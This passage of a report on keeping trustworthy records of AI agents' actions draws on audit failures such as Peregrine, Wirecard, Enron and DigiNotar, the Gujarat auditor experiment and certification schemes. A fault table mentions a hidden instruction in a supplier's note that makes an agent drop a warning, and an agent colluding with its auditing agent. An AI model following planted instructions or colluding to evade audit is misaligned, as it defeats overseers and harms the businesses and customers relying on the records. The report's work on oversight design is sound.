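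Deletion is harder to reconcile with custody. Emirdag requires that nobody can delete a record once the custodian has admitted it, but leaves the custodian to handle people's requests to see or erase their data, without giving a method. European law gives people a right to have their data erased in many circumstances. Because the format stores the digests separately from the content, a custodian could erase the content once the time for complaints had passed and keep the chain intact, but the draft would have to permit this.

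Storage is the smallest expense for small operators. Emirdag also requires them to keep signing keys in tamper-resistant hardware or an equivalent and to replace the keys at least once a year. A two-person company with a booking agent might have to rent this from its cloud host, which would again involve a platform in making the record. Exempting small operators would leave their customers with the least protection, even though small firms are the most likely to close. A threshold based on payment size would be fairer because it would treat a large transfer the same way whoever ran the agent.

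A custodian could also come to depend on one large client. Emirdag's test of independence is whether the custodian has an interest in the agent's behaviour. A firm that earned half its income from one operator might argue that it passed. Regulators could cap the share of a custodian's income from any one client, but with only a few very large operators in the market, a strict cap might leave no custodian able to serve them.

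Having one large custodian serve everyone is also risky. Erik P warns of concentration risk if a few companies control this kind of infrastructure behind closed doors. If that one custodian failed, a whole industry could lose its proofs. Sending each digest to a second custodian would reduce both risks, because an operator would have to corrupt two firms to rewrite a record, and at 32 bytes a digest the extra copy would cost very little.

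## What financial audit shows about outside evidence and paid auditors

A listed company keeps its own accounts, and an outside auditor checks them every year. A similar arrangement for AI agents would leave the logs with the operator and might make a separate custodian unnecessary. Auditors have had more than a century to learn what makes such checks reliable. Their failures suggest that it matters whether evidence presented as coming from outside the company really does, and who chooses and pays the auditor.

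### Asking the bank

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) regulates the auditors of companies listed in the United States. Under its evidence standard, *AS 1105*, auditors should generally treat information from a knowledgeable outsider as more reliable than information from the company alone. They should also generally prefer evidence they obtain themselves to evidence passed on by others, and originals to copies. More evidence of the same kind can't make up for poor quality. By that reasoning, a longer log from the shirt agent's operator wouldn't substitute for the retailer's order record.

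The usual way to get outside evidence is *confirmation*, in which the auditor writes to a company's bank, customer or supplier and asks what their records show. The current rules are in the PCAOB's *AS 2310* (2023), which applies to financial years ending on or after 15 June 2025. If someone else holds a company's cash, the auditor should confirm the balance with that party or look directly at its records. The auditor should choose the items to confirm, send the requests and receive the replies. If a bank sends its reply to the company by mistake, the auditor has to ask the bank to resend it directly to the auditor. The auditor can send requests through a messaging service unless the company could override the service's controls, for example because it owns a share of the service.

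The wording of the request matters too. An auditor can state the balance and ask the bank to agree, or send a blank form for the bank to fill in. Blank forms may give more reliable evidence, but fewer people answer them. The weakest kind of request asks for a reply only if the recipient disagrees, and the PCAOB doesn't accept it as sufficient on its own. An emailed order confirmation is similar, since a shopper who doesn't object may not have read it. Someone investigating a shopping agent should therefore ask the retailer what the agent ordered before showing the retailer the operator's version.

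Companies also give auditors evidence that they received from outsiders, such as a file of bank transactions. A new paragraph in AS 1105 requires the auditor to find out how the company obtained and stored this kind of electronic information, and then to test either whether the company changed it or the controls over its handling. According to the PCAOB (2025), the paragraph applies to financial years beginning on or after 15 December 2025. Digital signatures make this testing easier when the evidence concerns an AI agent. If an operator hands over a receipt that the retailer signed, an auditor who has the retailer's real public key can check in a fraction of a second whether the operator altered it.

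### Peregrine's post office box

Peregrine Financial Group was an American futures broker that had to keep its customers' money in separate bank accounts. Its owner, Russell Wasendorf, stole from those accounts and hid the theft with forged documents. In a signed confession quoted in InvestmentNews' *Peregrine chief Wasendorf lied to regulators, U.S. charges*, he wrote that the forgeries had gone undetected for nearly 20 years.

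In a passage of the confession reproduced by Fox (2012), Wasendorf explained that the bank statements were mailed directly to him. He made counterfeits within a few hours and gave them to the accounting department. The staff could then reconcile the firm's books with these in good faith and find that everything matched. A hash chain over those books would have preserved the false figures.

Peregrine's auditor did send confirmation requests. But the federal futures regulator, the CFTC (2013), found that she had let Peregrine's accounting staff prepare the request and choose the recipient. She posted it in the envelope they gave her, to a post office box that Wasendorf secretly controlled. He forged a bank employee's signature to confirm the false balance. Peregrine's 2011 accounts overstated its funds by more than $215 million. The CFTC barred the auditor from practising before it, and a court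 sentenced Wasendorf to 50 years in prison.

The National Futures Association, the industry's self-regulator, made a subtler mistake. It mailed its own requests in 2010 and 2011, so the company never handled them, but it took the address from a letter that supposedly came from the bank. Its president told the Senate in *Testimony of Daniel J. Roth* (2012) that the address, a post office box, didn't look odd because banks often use them for this kind of mail.

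In June 2012 the association told Peregrine that it was switching to web-based confirmation, which Peregrine had to authorise. Wasendorf authorised it on 8 July and attempted suicide the next day. Peregrine had just reported about $380 million of customers' money, with a little over half of it at US Bank. When regulators reached a branch manager by phone, they were told the account held about $5 million.

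The old paper requests had failed because Wasendorf supplied the address, and the new system presumably worked because he couldn't. An operator could use the same trick with signed records. If it gives an auditor both the retailers' receipts and the public keys for checking them, it can invent the receipts, sign them with its own keys and pass every test. The auditor has to get the keys from the retailers or from a register that the operator doesn't control.

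Parmalat, an Italian food company that collapsed in 2003, had used the same trick on its auditors before Wasendorf used it on the association. It had them send confirmation requests to an address that belonged to one of its own lawyers, according to Fortune (2020).

### Wirecard's trustee

Wirecard, a German payments company, filed for insolvency in June 2020 after admitting that €1.9 billion of its cash probably did not exist. A trustee was supposed to be holding some of the money for Wirecard at OCBC, a bank in Singapore. Between 2016 and 2018, the auditor, EY, did not check the balance directly with OCBC and relied on documents and screenshots from Wirecard and the trustee, according to *EY failed to ask for Wirecard bank statements for three years*, a Financial Times report carried by the Irish Times.

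EY nearly uncovered the Wirecard fraud in March 2016. The Irish Times' *EY came close to uncovering Wirecard fraud in 2016* (2023) reports that people in Singapore, Dubai and Munich failed to coordinate their stories, and the trustee made a statement that didn't fit. Wirecard's managers rushed to find an explanation, and the trustee then confirmed to EY that the cash was there. EY has cited Singapore's bank secrecy laws in its defence.

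Germany's Auditor Oversight Body (2023) concluded that the auditors had breached their professional duties for all three years. It fined EY €500,000 and barred it for two years from taking on new audits of public-interest companies, though Accounting Today's *EY Germany handed two-year ban after audit failures* notes that existing clients could renew. The criminal case is still open. Wirecard's former chief executive, Markus Braun, says he was a victim of the fraud, a claim the judges called baseless in September, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Wirecard-Prozess* (2026). The verdict is expected on 14 January, according to Heute's *Vor Wirecard-Urteil* (2026).

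Wirecard's trustee is an uncomfortable precedent for independent custodians because it was a separate party on paper, and its word made Wirecard's screenshots look more believable. Unlike the trustee, which couldn't produce the money, a custodian of agent records can produce what it claims to hold. But if the custodian got the record from the operator, its confirmation proves only that the operator sent it. An auditor who needs to know whether a payment took place should still ask the payment network.

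### Arthur Andersen's files

An auditor's papers are evidence too. The energy company Enron went bankrupt in December 2001 after years of hiding debts. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had charged it about $25 million for auditing in 2000 and $27 million for other services, so Andersen risked losing a lot of income by objecting.

In October 2001, as Enron's troubles became public, an Andersen lawyer suggested reminding the Enron team of the firm's document retention policy, which required staff to keep what supported the final audit and throw the rest away. Staff shredded papers and deleted emails for weeks, until 9 November, the day after the SEC served a subpoena. A jury convicted Andersen of obstructing justice in 2002. By the time the Supreme Court overturned the verdict in *Arthur Andersen LLP v. United States* (2005), the firm had almost ceased to exist. The Court ruled that the judge's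 instructions had allowed the jury to convict without finding that Andersen knew it was doing wrong.

Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which created the PCAOB and led the SEC to adopt a retention rule. Auditors of listed companies must now keep their working papers for seven years, along with related emails and other documents containing conclusions, opinions, analyses or financial data. The rule expressly covers material that contradicts the auditor's final view, which a firm would most like to discard. Under the PCAOB's documentation standard, auditors have a short time to assemble the file. After that they may add to it but not delete anything, and they must note who made each addition, when and why.

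Anyone who audits an agent should keep a similar file, with copies of the log entries they relied on. If the operator's log later disappears, these copies may be all that is left of it. If the auditor is an AI agent, the file should also include its prompts, tool calls and intermediate results.

Sarbanes-Oxley gave the job of choosing the auditor to a committee of the company's board, whose members can't be its managers, but the company still pays the auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) notes that three former SEC chairmen had asked Congress to make companies change auditors regularly, and that Congress did not. The paper describes what happened when a regulator in India went further.

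### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, plants with a high potential for pollution in Gujarat have had to hire a private auditor to measure their emissions and report them to the state regulator. Everyone involved thought the reports were unreliable. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper audit would have cost roughly 40,000 rupees for the textile plants that made up most of the sample. Some auditors probably never took the measurements.

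Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different system in 2009 and 2010. They randomly assigned about half of the 473 eligible plants in the Ahmedabad and Surat regions to the new rules.

| | Usual system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | A random draw |
| Who paid | The plant, at a negotiated price | A central fund, at 45,000 rupees per audit |
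| Who checked the auditor | Almost nobody | Engineering colleges, which repeated a random 20% of readings |
| Reward for accuracy | None | In the second year, 35,000 to 52,500 rupees depending on accuracy |

The colleges arrived unannounced, typically ten days after the auditor, and measured the same pollutants in the same places. Late in the second year, they also visited plants under the usual system and found that the auditors' reports there were badly wrong. For airborne particles, auditors reported that 7% of these plants were above the legal limit, while the colleges found that 59% were. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' figures were just below the limit, where they would attract little attention.

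Across all pollutants, about 29% of readings under the usual system falsely showed a plant within the limit. The new rules cut that share by roughly 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported higher pollution at the plants under the new rules. This makes it unlikely that the drop in false readings came simply from the experiment attracting more honest auditors.

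Plants under the new rules also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations six months after the last audits. The improvement came mostly from water pollution at the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit did not increase significantly. Accurate reports probably changed behaviour mainly at the dirtiest plants because the regulator was more likely to act on extreme violations. It ordered closure or cut off utilities, or threatened to, in over 70% of cases where a plant exceeded the limit tenfold, but in fewer than 10% where a plant exceeded it by less than 50%.

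The experiment can't separate the effects of the four changes, because every plant in the new system got all of them. Duflo and colleagues expect that some would fail alone. Higher pay without checks would give auditors more money to keep or hand back to the plant, and random assignment achieves little if the fee doesn't cover an honest audit. Reported pollution rose by about 0.26 standard deviations when the accuracy bonus began, which is some separate evidence that the bonus helped. But the bonus started for everyone in the new system at once, so something else that changed that year could have contributed.

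Gujarat adopted random assignment of auditors across the state in 2015, using software so that neither officials nor auditors can influence the choice (J-PAL, *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*). The rules also include double-checking auditors' work (J-PAL, *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution*).

This is the best evidence for having a public body assign auditors or custodians and pay them from a common fund. It comes from one industry in one state, and the experiment lasted two years, too short to see whether the colleges would eventually collude with the auditors. Large accounting firms also have reputations to protect, which may discourage lax audits, though Andersen had one of the best reputations and its audits still failed.

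Copying the 20% recheck would be harder because an agent's purchase happens once, whereas a chimney is still smoking ten days later. One substitute is to ask the retailers about a random sample of orders. Another comes from a theoretical paper by David Rahman, cited by Duflo and colleagues, in which whoever pays for the monitoring secretly changes something and sees whether the monitor reports it. For example, a regulator could open ordinary customer accounts, have an agent buy 50 small items, and check whether all 50 purchases appear in the log.

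Suppose an operator leaves out one purchase in ten at random and can't recognise the test accounts. Its chance of passing is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 1 in 200. If it leaves out only one in a thousand, it passes 95% of the time. Test purchases could therefore expose an operator that routinely omits records, but not one that hides a single embarrassing case.

### Three kinds of independence

An audit of an agent can fail in a way that has no close parallel in Gujarat. If the auditor uses an AI system built on the same model as the agent, the two may miss the same things. Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore grade an audit from 0 to 3 on three scales. One is the evidence grade described earlier, which depends on who could have altered the record unnoticed. The other two concern the auditor:

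| Grade | Who controls the auditor | What the auditor's AI shares with the agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent or its operators review themselves | Model, instructions, safeguards, tools and host |
| 1 | A second team under the same managers | Tools, safeguards or host, but a different model version |
| 2 | A separate firm that the audited company pays | At most a cloud host |
| 3 | A third party appoints and pays, and the auditor has enforceable access | No trained component, and its data arrives by a separate route |

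The overall grade is the lowest of the three grades. Ghanem and Al-Bander argue that someone who wants an undeserved clean report needs to defeat only one of the three protections. A regulator's own auditor would score 0 if it used the agent's model and relied on the agent's account of itself. If a company won't reveal which model it uses, the grade on the second scale can't be higher than 1.

The worry about shared models has some support. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a study of nine AI judges from seven model families, whose mistakes overlapped so much that together they provided only about as much information as two independent judges. The standard formula for the effective number of judges is n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ), where n is the number of judges and ρ is the correlation between their errors. Nine judges with a correlation of 0.44 give about 2. Adding more judges at that correlation can never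 raise the result above 1/ρ, or about 2.3. Those judges were rating text, so the figure may not apply to audits.

People share blind spots too. In a 1986 experiment, also cited by Ghanem and Al-Bander, researchers had people independently write 27 versions of a program to the same specification. The versions failed together far more often than they would have by chance.

### An audit of a purchasing agent

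Ghanem and Al-Bander apply the grades to an agent that checks each of a company's invoices against the order and the record of what arrived, and flags any mismatch. They consider four faults and calculate how likely different audits are to find and report one that the agent missed. In the table, the numbers after each audit are its grades for control, shared technology and evidence.

| Fault | Internal team, same model family, ordinary logs (1, 0, 1) | Regulator's auditor, different model, ordinary logs (3, 3, 1) | Outside firm, different model, attested records (2, 3, 3) |
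|---|---|---|---|
| A hidden instruction in a supplier's note makes the agent drop a warning | 5.9% | 85.9% | 77.3% |
| A duplicate invoice has altered payee details | 5.9% | 100% | 90.0% |
| The operator edits the log afterwards | 0% | 0% | 90.0% |
| The agent and the auditing agent secretly cooperate | 0% | 0% | 77.3% |

The 5.9% mentioned earlier is the share of the purchasing agent's missed faults that the auditing agent both finds and reports. Suppose the purchasing agent misses 10 faults in every 100. With the assumed 90% share of common causes, the auditing agent misses nine of those ten too. It catches the tenth about 99% of the time, so it finds 9.9% of the faults the purchasing agent missed. The assumed reporting rate is 60%, and 0.6 × 9.9% is about 5.9%.

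If the share of common causes varies between 80% and 95%, and the reporting rate between 40% and 80%, the result ranges from 2.0% to 15.7%. The calculation leaves out anything the human team might discover through its own tests, so it estimates only what a second AI agent adds. It also doesn't account for the burden of false alarms. Ghanem and Al-Bander say nobody should quote the figure as a detection rate for an actual system.

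The zeros rest on a different assumption, that the last two faults leave nothing to examine unless the log is tamper-evident. That is too pessimistic for purchasing, because the supplier and the bank also have records. Wasendorf could forge every document in Peregrine's files, but one call to the bank exposed him. An auditor with ordinary logs and good access to counterparties might discover an edited entry that is undetectable in the model.

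However, the model seems to overestimate how much auditors report when the audited company pays them. It assumes that they report 90% of what they find. In Gujarat's usual system, about 44% of the colleges' readings exceeded the limit, but only about 16% of the auditors' readings did, so the auditors disclosed roughly a third of the violations. Some auditors probably hadn't looked, so the shortfall includes violations they failed to detect as well as ones they failed to report, and Gujarat was an unusually bad market. Still, replacing 90% with 35% would lower the outside firm's 77% in the table to about 30%.

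This affects what an operator or regulator should fix first. With Ghanem and Al-Bander's numbers, an internal team with a different model and attested records has at least a 51.6% chance of finding each of the four faults. An outside firm that uses the agent's own model family on tamper-evident records has only an 8.9% chance for each of three of them. Changing the technology looks about six times as valuable as changing who employs the auditor. The Gujarat results suggest that how the auditor is chosen and paid may matter much more than this comparison implies, at least where nobody checks the auditor's work.

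The weakest-grade rule can also rank audits in the wrong order. That internal team gets an overall grade of 1 because it works for the company. An audit that scores 2 on all three scales gets a 2, although its chance of finding the hardest faults is lower, at 45.8%. Ghanem and Al-Bander accept this and want auditors to publish all three grades. They found that averaging the grades would be worse. Across all 64 combinations of grades, the average gave an audit too much credit in 92% of cases, compared with 27% for the weakest-grade rule. The separate grade for evidence is the useful part for custody, because hiring a better auditor does not prevent a log from being edited.

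### What carries over to agents

Accountants have a check that agents' logs lack. In *double-entry bookkeeping*, a company records each transaction in at least two accounts. If it buys a $30 shirt to resell, its inventory rises by $30 and its cash falls by $30. Recording only one of these changes leaves the totals unequal. The cash at the start of the year, plus receipts and minus payments, must also equal the cash at the end, which the bank can confirm.

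Auditors can check an agent's payments against outside evidence because each payment changes a balance that somebody else keeps. Most of its other actions change no such balance, so if an operator deletes the record of an email, a search or an altered appointment, the accounts still add up. Financial audit is therefore a good guide for agents that spend money, but a poor one for agents that handle messages or personal data.

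Auditors also *reperform* controls, which means they repeat a check themselves to see whether they get the same result. This works for a fixed rule, such as whether an order was under $30 and had an approval attached. It doesn't work reliably for the agent's decision, because language models usually choose their words with some randomness, the shop may have changed its prices, and the provider may have retired the model. An agent that behaves well when rerun may still have misbehaved the first time, so someone has to keep the original inputs and outputs.

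The number of actions an agent takes is less of an obstacle to auditing than it seems. Auditors have traditionally examined samples because people had to read the documents. AS 1105 allows them to test every item if they can automate the test, and software can read agents' logs. A program could check millions of purchases against their price limits overnight, while an accountant might check a sample of 60.

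Futures regulators made this change after Peregrine. Previously, they had confirmed bank balances once a year. By July 2013, banks were sending them daily reports on more than 2,000 customer accounts, which software compared with the brokers' own reports (Roth, 2013, *Testimony of Daniel J. Roth*). Payment networks could supply a similar daily list of agents' purchases, probably at little cost, since they already have the data.

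If the program takes each entry in the operator's log and looks for the matching payment, it can find invented purchases but not purchases missing from the log. To find those, it has to take each payment and look for the matching log entry. Even then, a daily comparison could come too late to stop an agent that places a thousand orders in an hour. Preventing those orders requires a check before each purchase, such as the signed limits in the payment protocols.

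Confirmation is harder to scale for agents than for companies. A company has a few banks, which answer auditors routinely and have little reason to lie. An agent may deal with thousands of shops, many of which would ignore a request or want to protect a sale. Under AS 2310, auditors have to consider whether the people they ask have a motive to mislead them, and an investigator of agents would have to do this much more often. Some counterparties will be other agents, and confirmation from any run by the same operator would be no more reliable than the operator's own word.

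A clean audit also doesn't show whether a particular shopper's record is right. Auditors look for errors large enough to affect investors' decisions, and they give an opinion on the accounts as a whole. If an operator's logs were right for 99.9% of ten million purchases, an auditor might reasonably be satisfied, even though 10,000 customers would have a wrong record. The card issuer could use an annual audit to judge how far to trust this operator's logs in general, but it would still need the entry with "do not buy" in it to decide who pays for the shirt.

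## What certification shows about vouching for others

A shopper won't commission an audit before giving an agent a credit card, but might look for a certificate. In *certification*, a body examines a product, company or process and states that it meets a published standard. It usually does this before anything has gone wrong, and people then rely on the certificate without seeing the evidence. An audit covers a period that has ended, whereas a certificate amounts to a prediction that future purchases will go like the ones the certifier examined.

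For agents, a body could certify the agent, the operator's logging or the custodian:

| What the body certifies | What it would examine | What that would tell the bank in the shirt dispute |
|---|---|---|
| The agent | Whether it obeys limits such as "do not buy" in tests | The agent usually obeys, though it may not have done so this time |
| The operator's logging | Whether every tool call reaches the log, and who can edit or delete it | A record of the checkout should exist |
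| The custodian | Its independence, security, finances and ability to return a record | The record is the one the operator sent |

A certificate for the agent would go out of date fastest, because operators often change the model or the instructions. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn that a conclusion about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks. They want findings to lapse automatically when the assumptions behind them no longer hold. Logging software probably changes less often, so a certificate for it should last longer. It would also be more useful in a dispute, since the bank needs to know what this agent did on this occasion.

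### The implants that TÜV Rheinland didn't test

In the EU, the maker of a high-risk medical device hires a *notified body*, an organisation that a government has authorised to certify such products. Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French maker of breast implants, chose the German testing company TÜV Rheinland to audit its quality system. In 2010 the French authorities found that PIP had been filling implants with industrial silicone. Hundreds of thousands of women had received the implants, and PIP soon became insolvent.

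TÜV Rheinland announced its visits in advance, and PIP's staff hid the industrial silicone before the inspectors arrived. Elisabeth Schmitt, who received the implants in Germany in 2008 and later had them removed, sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000. She argued that PIP's delivery notes and invoices would have shown that the manufacturer wasn't using the approved silicone.

According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment in Case C-219/15* (2017), a notified body had no general duty under the rules at the time to make unannounced inspections, test devices or examine business records. It had to take all necessary steps only when evidence suggested that a device might not comply. A notified body that made few checks was therefore unlikely to find evidence that would require it to do more.

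The court also held that notified bodies exist to protect the people who use the devices. But Palmer and Campbell (2017) explain in *Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* that the court left national courts to decide whether a patient could claim compensation from a notified body. Those courts disagreed, so a patient's chance of compensation depended heavily on where she sued. National Law Review's *Liability Spotlight now on the Notified Bodies* reports that a court in Toulon, France, found TÜV Rheinland liable in 2013, whether or not PIP had deceived it, while German courts found it not liable. Germany's highest civil court rejected Schmitt's claim in June 2017. In 2021 a Paris appeal court found TÜV Rheinland negligent, after another French appeal court had cleared it.

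The EU's Medical Devices Regulation, adopted in 2017 and applied from May 2021, changed the duties of notified bodies. They had to make an unannounced visit to each manufacturer at least once every five years and test samples of its devices. For the riskiest devices, they also had to check, where appropriate, that the quantity of material a manufacturer had bought matched the number of devices it had made. The same lead auditor generally could not attend a manufacturer's audits for more than three years in a row. The manufacturer still chose and paid the notified body.

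The check on quantities is the most useful of these changes for agents because it can reveal what the manufacturer's records leave out. Similarly, a payment network's list of charges can reveal purchases missing from an operator's log. A certifier that reviewed only the operator's written procedures would be in much the same position as TÜV Rheinland.

### DigiNotar's missing certificates

When a browser connects to Google, it must check that the encryption key it receives belongs to Google. A *certificate authority* vouches for this by signing a certificate that links the website's name to its key. DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, also issued certificates for government services and for electronic signatures with the legal force of handwritten ones.

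*Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012) reconstructs how an intruder used DigiNotar's systems against the people who relied on them. The intruder entered DigiNotar's network on 17 June 2011, reached the servers that managed certificates on 1 July and issued the first false certificate on 10 July. DigiNotar detected the breach on 19 July and revoked the false certificates it knew about. By the end of July, it believed it had contained the intrusion.

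It had missed a certificate for Google, which someone used for weeks to intercept connections to Google from about 300,000 users, almost all of them in Iran. The certificate became public on 28 August.

DigiNotar could not work out which other certificates the intruder had issued. It generally kept its log files on the same servers the intruder controlled, and Hoogstraaten and colleagues found evidence of tampering. This meant that the lack of suspicious entries in a log couldn't rule out an intrusion, although their presence could suggest one. The investigators identified 531 false certificates and found serial numbers that matched nothing in DigiNotar's official records.

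Browser makers therefore couldn't block just the false certificates and had to stop trusting DigiNotar altogether. This also affected many legitimate Dutch websites, and the company went bankrupt. A custodian of agents' records that kept its own logs this way could likewise be unable to tell a bank which records were genuine.

An independent auditor had examined DigiNotar every year against the European standard for certificate authorities. Yet *Operation Black Tulip*, an analysis by the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, lists missing antivirus protection, weak administrator passwords and insufficient logging at DigiNotar. ENISA suggested that existing audit and certification schemes might need revision.

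ENISA also pointed out that browsers trusted about 600 certificate authorities, and any of them could vouch for any website. Google gained little by choosing a careful one, because an attacker could break into a careless one instead. Certified custodians would create a similar problem if banks accepted records from all of them equally, since an operator with something to hide could choose the laxest.

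### Certificates that everyone can see

The DigiNotar breach led to *Certificate Transparency*, which makes certificates publicly checkable. Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) explains how it works. Several independent organisations, including Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, run public transparency logs. A certificate authority submits each certificate to some of these logs, and each log returns a signed timestamp. Many browsers reject a certificate unless it comes with timestamps from at least two logs. Website owners can search the logs for certificates they never requested.

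An intruder who takes over a certificate authority can still issue a false certificate for Google. But browsers that require timestamps from certificate logs will reject it unless the intruder first submits it to those logs, which Google can search.

The browser's refusal gives the authority a strong reason to log everything, which hashing alone cannot do. Retailers could put the same pressure on operators by rejecting any agent's order that lacked a receipt from a log. The shirt agent's operator would then have had to register the order before the retailer shipped anything.

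Requiring a receipt works only where another party can refuse the action. An email provider would probably deliver an agent's message without a receipt, and a website's owner has no chance to refuse an agent that breaks in. Purchases are also private, unlike website certificates, so a public log should contain only digests of them. The user would then be one of the few people able to tell whether an entry was wrong.

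Someone also has to watch the logs. Between February 2024 and August 2025, a certificate authority called Fina issued 12 certificates without Cloudflare's authorisation for 1.1.1.1, the address of a Cloudflare service that looks up websites' numerical addresses. Fina submitted the certificates to the public logs, but Cloudflare did not notice them for a year and a half, even though it ran a log itself and offered its customers a monitoring service.

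Cloudflare gives three reasons for missing the certificates. Its system didn't raise alerts for certificates issued to IP addresses. It had too many certificates of its own to review by hand, and hadn't filtered the alerts well enough. Because the alerts were noisy, it hadn't turned them on for all its domains. Outsiders eventually spotted the certificates, and Cloudflare's staff misrouted two reports before a third, sent to a public mailing list, reached the right team.

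Fina said the certificates were internal tests and that it had destroyed the private keys. Cloudflare couldn't verify this, but it found no evidence of misuse. It was lucky that the certificates were logged, since most programs that use this kind of service don't require logging. Cloudflare's later post, *Certificate Transparency Monitoring is now generally available*, describes a filter that removes alerts about certificates Cloudflare manages itself, so that the remaining alerts deserve attention.

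A household whose agent buys groceries, tickets and shirts would need a similar filter, because few people will check an alert for every purchase. The filter would alert them only to purchases without a matching approval. To do that, the software would need the link between instruction and purchase that was missing in the shirt dispute.

### A presumption in the operator's favour

The June 2026 U.S. Senate draft of the AI AGENT Act would give certification legal weight. It would let the FTC recognise independent bodies that publish standards for agents and periodically assess whether agents meet them. The standards would have to be at least as strict as the Act's own duties, including the duty to keep records.

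A valid certificate would create a *rebuttable presumption* that the operator had complied. If the FTC accused a certified operator of failing to keep records, the FTC would have to produce evidence that the operator had not kept them. Much of that evidence would be in the operator's own systems. The presumption would be safer if it applied only when the operator could produce the records.

The draft doesn't say how often assessments must happen, and it doesn't require surprise visits or test purchases. Companies could register their agents by declaring that they comply. The FTC or a recognised body would then have 180 days to evaluate the registration, so an agent could apparently operate for about six months before anyone checked it.

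The draft's test of independence is about ownership and income. The FTC could not recognise a body that a single agent provider or large platform owned or controlled, or that earned most of its revenue from one. This would exclude a certifier that an operator had set up for itself, but it would have missed most of the conflicts described so far:

| Who vouched | For whom | Would the revenue test have excluded them? |
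|---|---|---|
| TÜV Rheinland | PIP | No. TÜV Rheinland's revenue was over €1 billion a year, many times PIP's sales |
| Arthur Andersen | Enron | No. Enron's $52 million was well under 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue |
| Private auditors in Gujarat | Polluting plants | Mostly not, if they had several clients |
| Peregrine's auditor | Peregrine | Possibly, because she ran a very small practice |

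Andersen still had $52 million to lose, and its partners on the Enron account had much more of their careers at stake than Enron's share of the firm's revenue suggests. In Gujarat, an auditor that reported honestly risked losing future work from other plants. A test based on one client's share of income doesn't account for this kind of pressure. It would even allow a certifier to get all its income from three operators, a third from each.

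The revenue test also wouldn't have prevented the failure of DigiNotar's audit if the problem was a superficial examination. It would be better to combine the test with the random assignment, central payment and repeat checks used in the Gujarat experiment. The test would still be useful as a minimum, since even a randomly assigned body shouldn't belong to the company it examines.

### AI certificates in 2026

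*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) documents 30 prominent agents as they stood at the end of 2025. Its researchers found no information about third-party testing for 23 of them, and only three had documented tests: Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's ChatGPT and OpenAI's Codex. Developers disclosed no results from internal safety tests for 25 of the agents.

General business certificates were much more common, and only five of the 30 had no documented compliance standards. Many of these certificates cover information security or a company's general controls, so they provide little evidence of whether an agent obeys instructions. HubSpot's Breeze agents, for example, had such certificates and had undergone a security test, but HubSpot didn't publish the test's method or results. The index relies on public information, so some companies may have tested more than it shows, but a shopper can't rely on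 unpublished tests.

The main international standard for AI certification, ISO/IEC 42001, covers a company's *management system*, meaning its policies, responsibilities and procedures for AI. One control requires the company to decide when to keep event logs, which must at least cover the time the AI system is in use. ISMS.online, a compliance software company, interprets these logs as including decisions, changes and exceptions. A related standard, ISO/IEC 42006, sets requirements for the bodies that issue the certificates. Ghanem and Al-Bander note that it covers those bodies' impartiality but not whether the evidence they rely on could have been altered.

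The EU's AI Act also uses notified bodies, but providers assess their own systems for most of the high-risk uses it lists, including hiring and credit. An agent that refuses loans could therefore enter the market with less outside scrutiny than PIP's implants received.

### A certificate from the insurer

AIUC-1 is more specific to agents. Its creator, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), launched publicly in July 2025 with $15 million in funding and a plan to combine insurance, audits and certification, according to Fortune (2025). In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, the security executive Lenny Zeltser describes a framework of more than 50 controls, including protection against unauthorised actions. An outside firm audits the vendor once a year. AIUC also repeats technical tests every quarter, which should catch some of the changes that make a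 certificate outdated.

AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the technical tests, issues the certificate and sells the insurance. The vendor chooses its auditor and decides which agent to have certified. Zack Korman, who found the gap in Copilot's audit log, argues that this creates conflicts of interest at every step. Zeltser compares the arrangement to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies paid the agencies that rated them.

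AIUC's founders reply that the insurance gives them a reason to be strict, because AIUC would lose money if certified agents caused losses. This is a better incentive than TÜV Rheinland had, but it applies only to losses the policy covers. A shopper who gives up on a $30 complaint costs the insurer nothing. Like other insurers, AIUC also has an interest in finding, after a large loss, that the customer broke the rules, which in this case AIUC wrote. The draft Act's revenue test would allow all of this as long as AIUC had enough clients.

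AIUC-1's logging control, reproduced in myctrl.tools' *Log model activity*, requires vendors to keep logs of an AI system's actions and outputs "where permitted", with a review every 12 months. Typical evidence includes a screenshot of the logging code or settings. A screenshot can show that logging was configured on the day it was taken, but not that the log contains a particular action, such as a purchase.

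HITRUST, a US certification organisation, is more precise about what logs must contain. For AI systems, they must include the exact input and output, the time, the user's account, where the request came from and the model version. In the shirt dispute, the logs would preserve "do not buy" and probably the agent's request to press the checkout button. But the certified organisation manages the logs under its own policy, so it might delete them before the shopper complains.

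### How much an assurance level promises

AVERI, the organisation that led the work on *Frontier AI Auditing*, promotes outside audits of the companies that develop the most advanced AI. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, so that readers can tell how much confidence an audit deserves:

| Level | Duration and rough cost | Rules on the auditor's income | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
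| 1 | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | Disclosure of conflicts | Any intentional concealment |
| 2 | Several months; $1 million or more | Income from varied sources | Long-running concealment and sophisticated fraud |
| 3 | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Payment from someone other than the audited company | Compromised monitoring or collusion between several parties |
| 4 | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Several independently selected teams, probably with government involvement | Entirely new ways of evading the checks |

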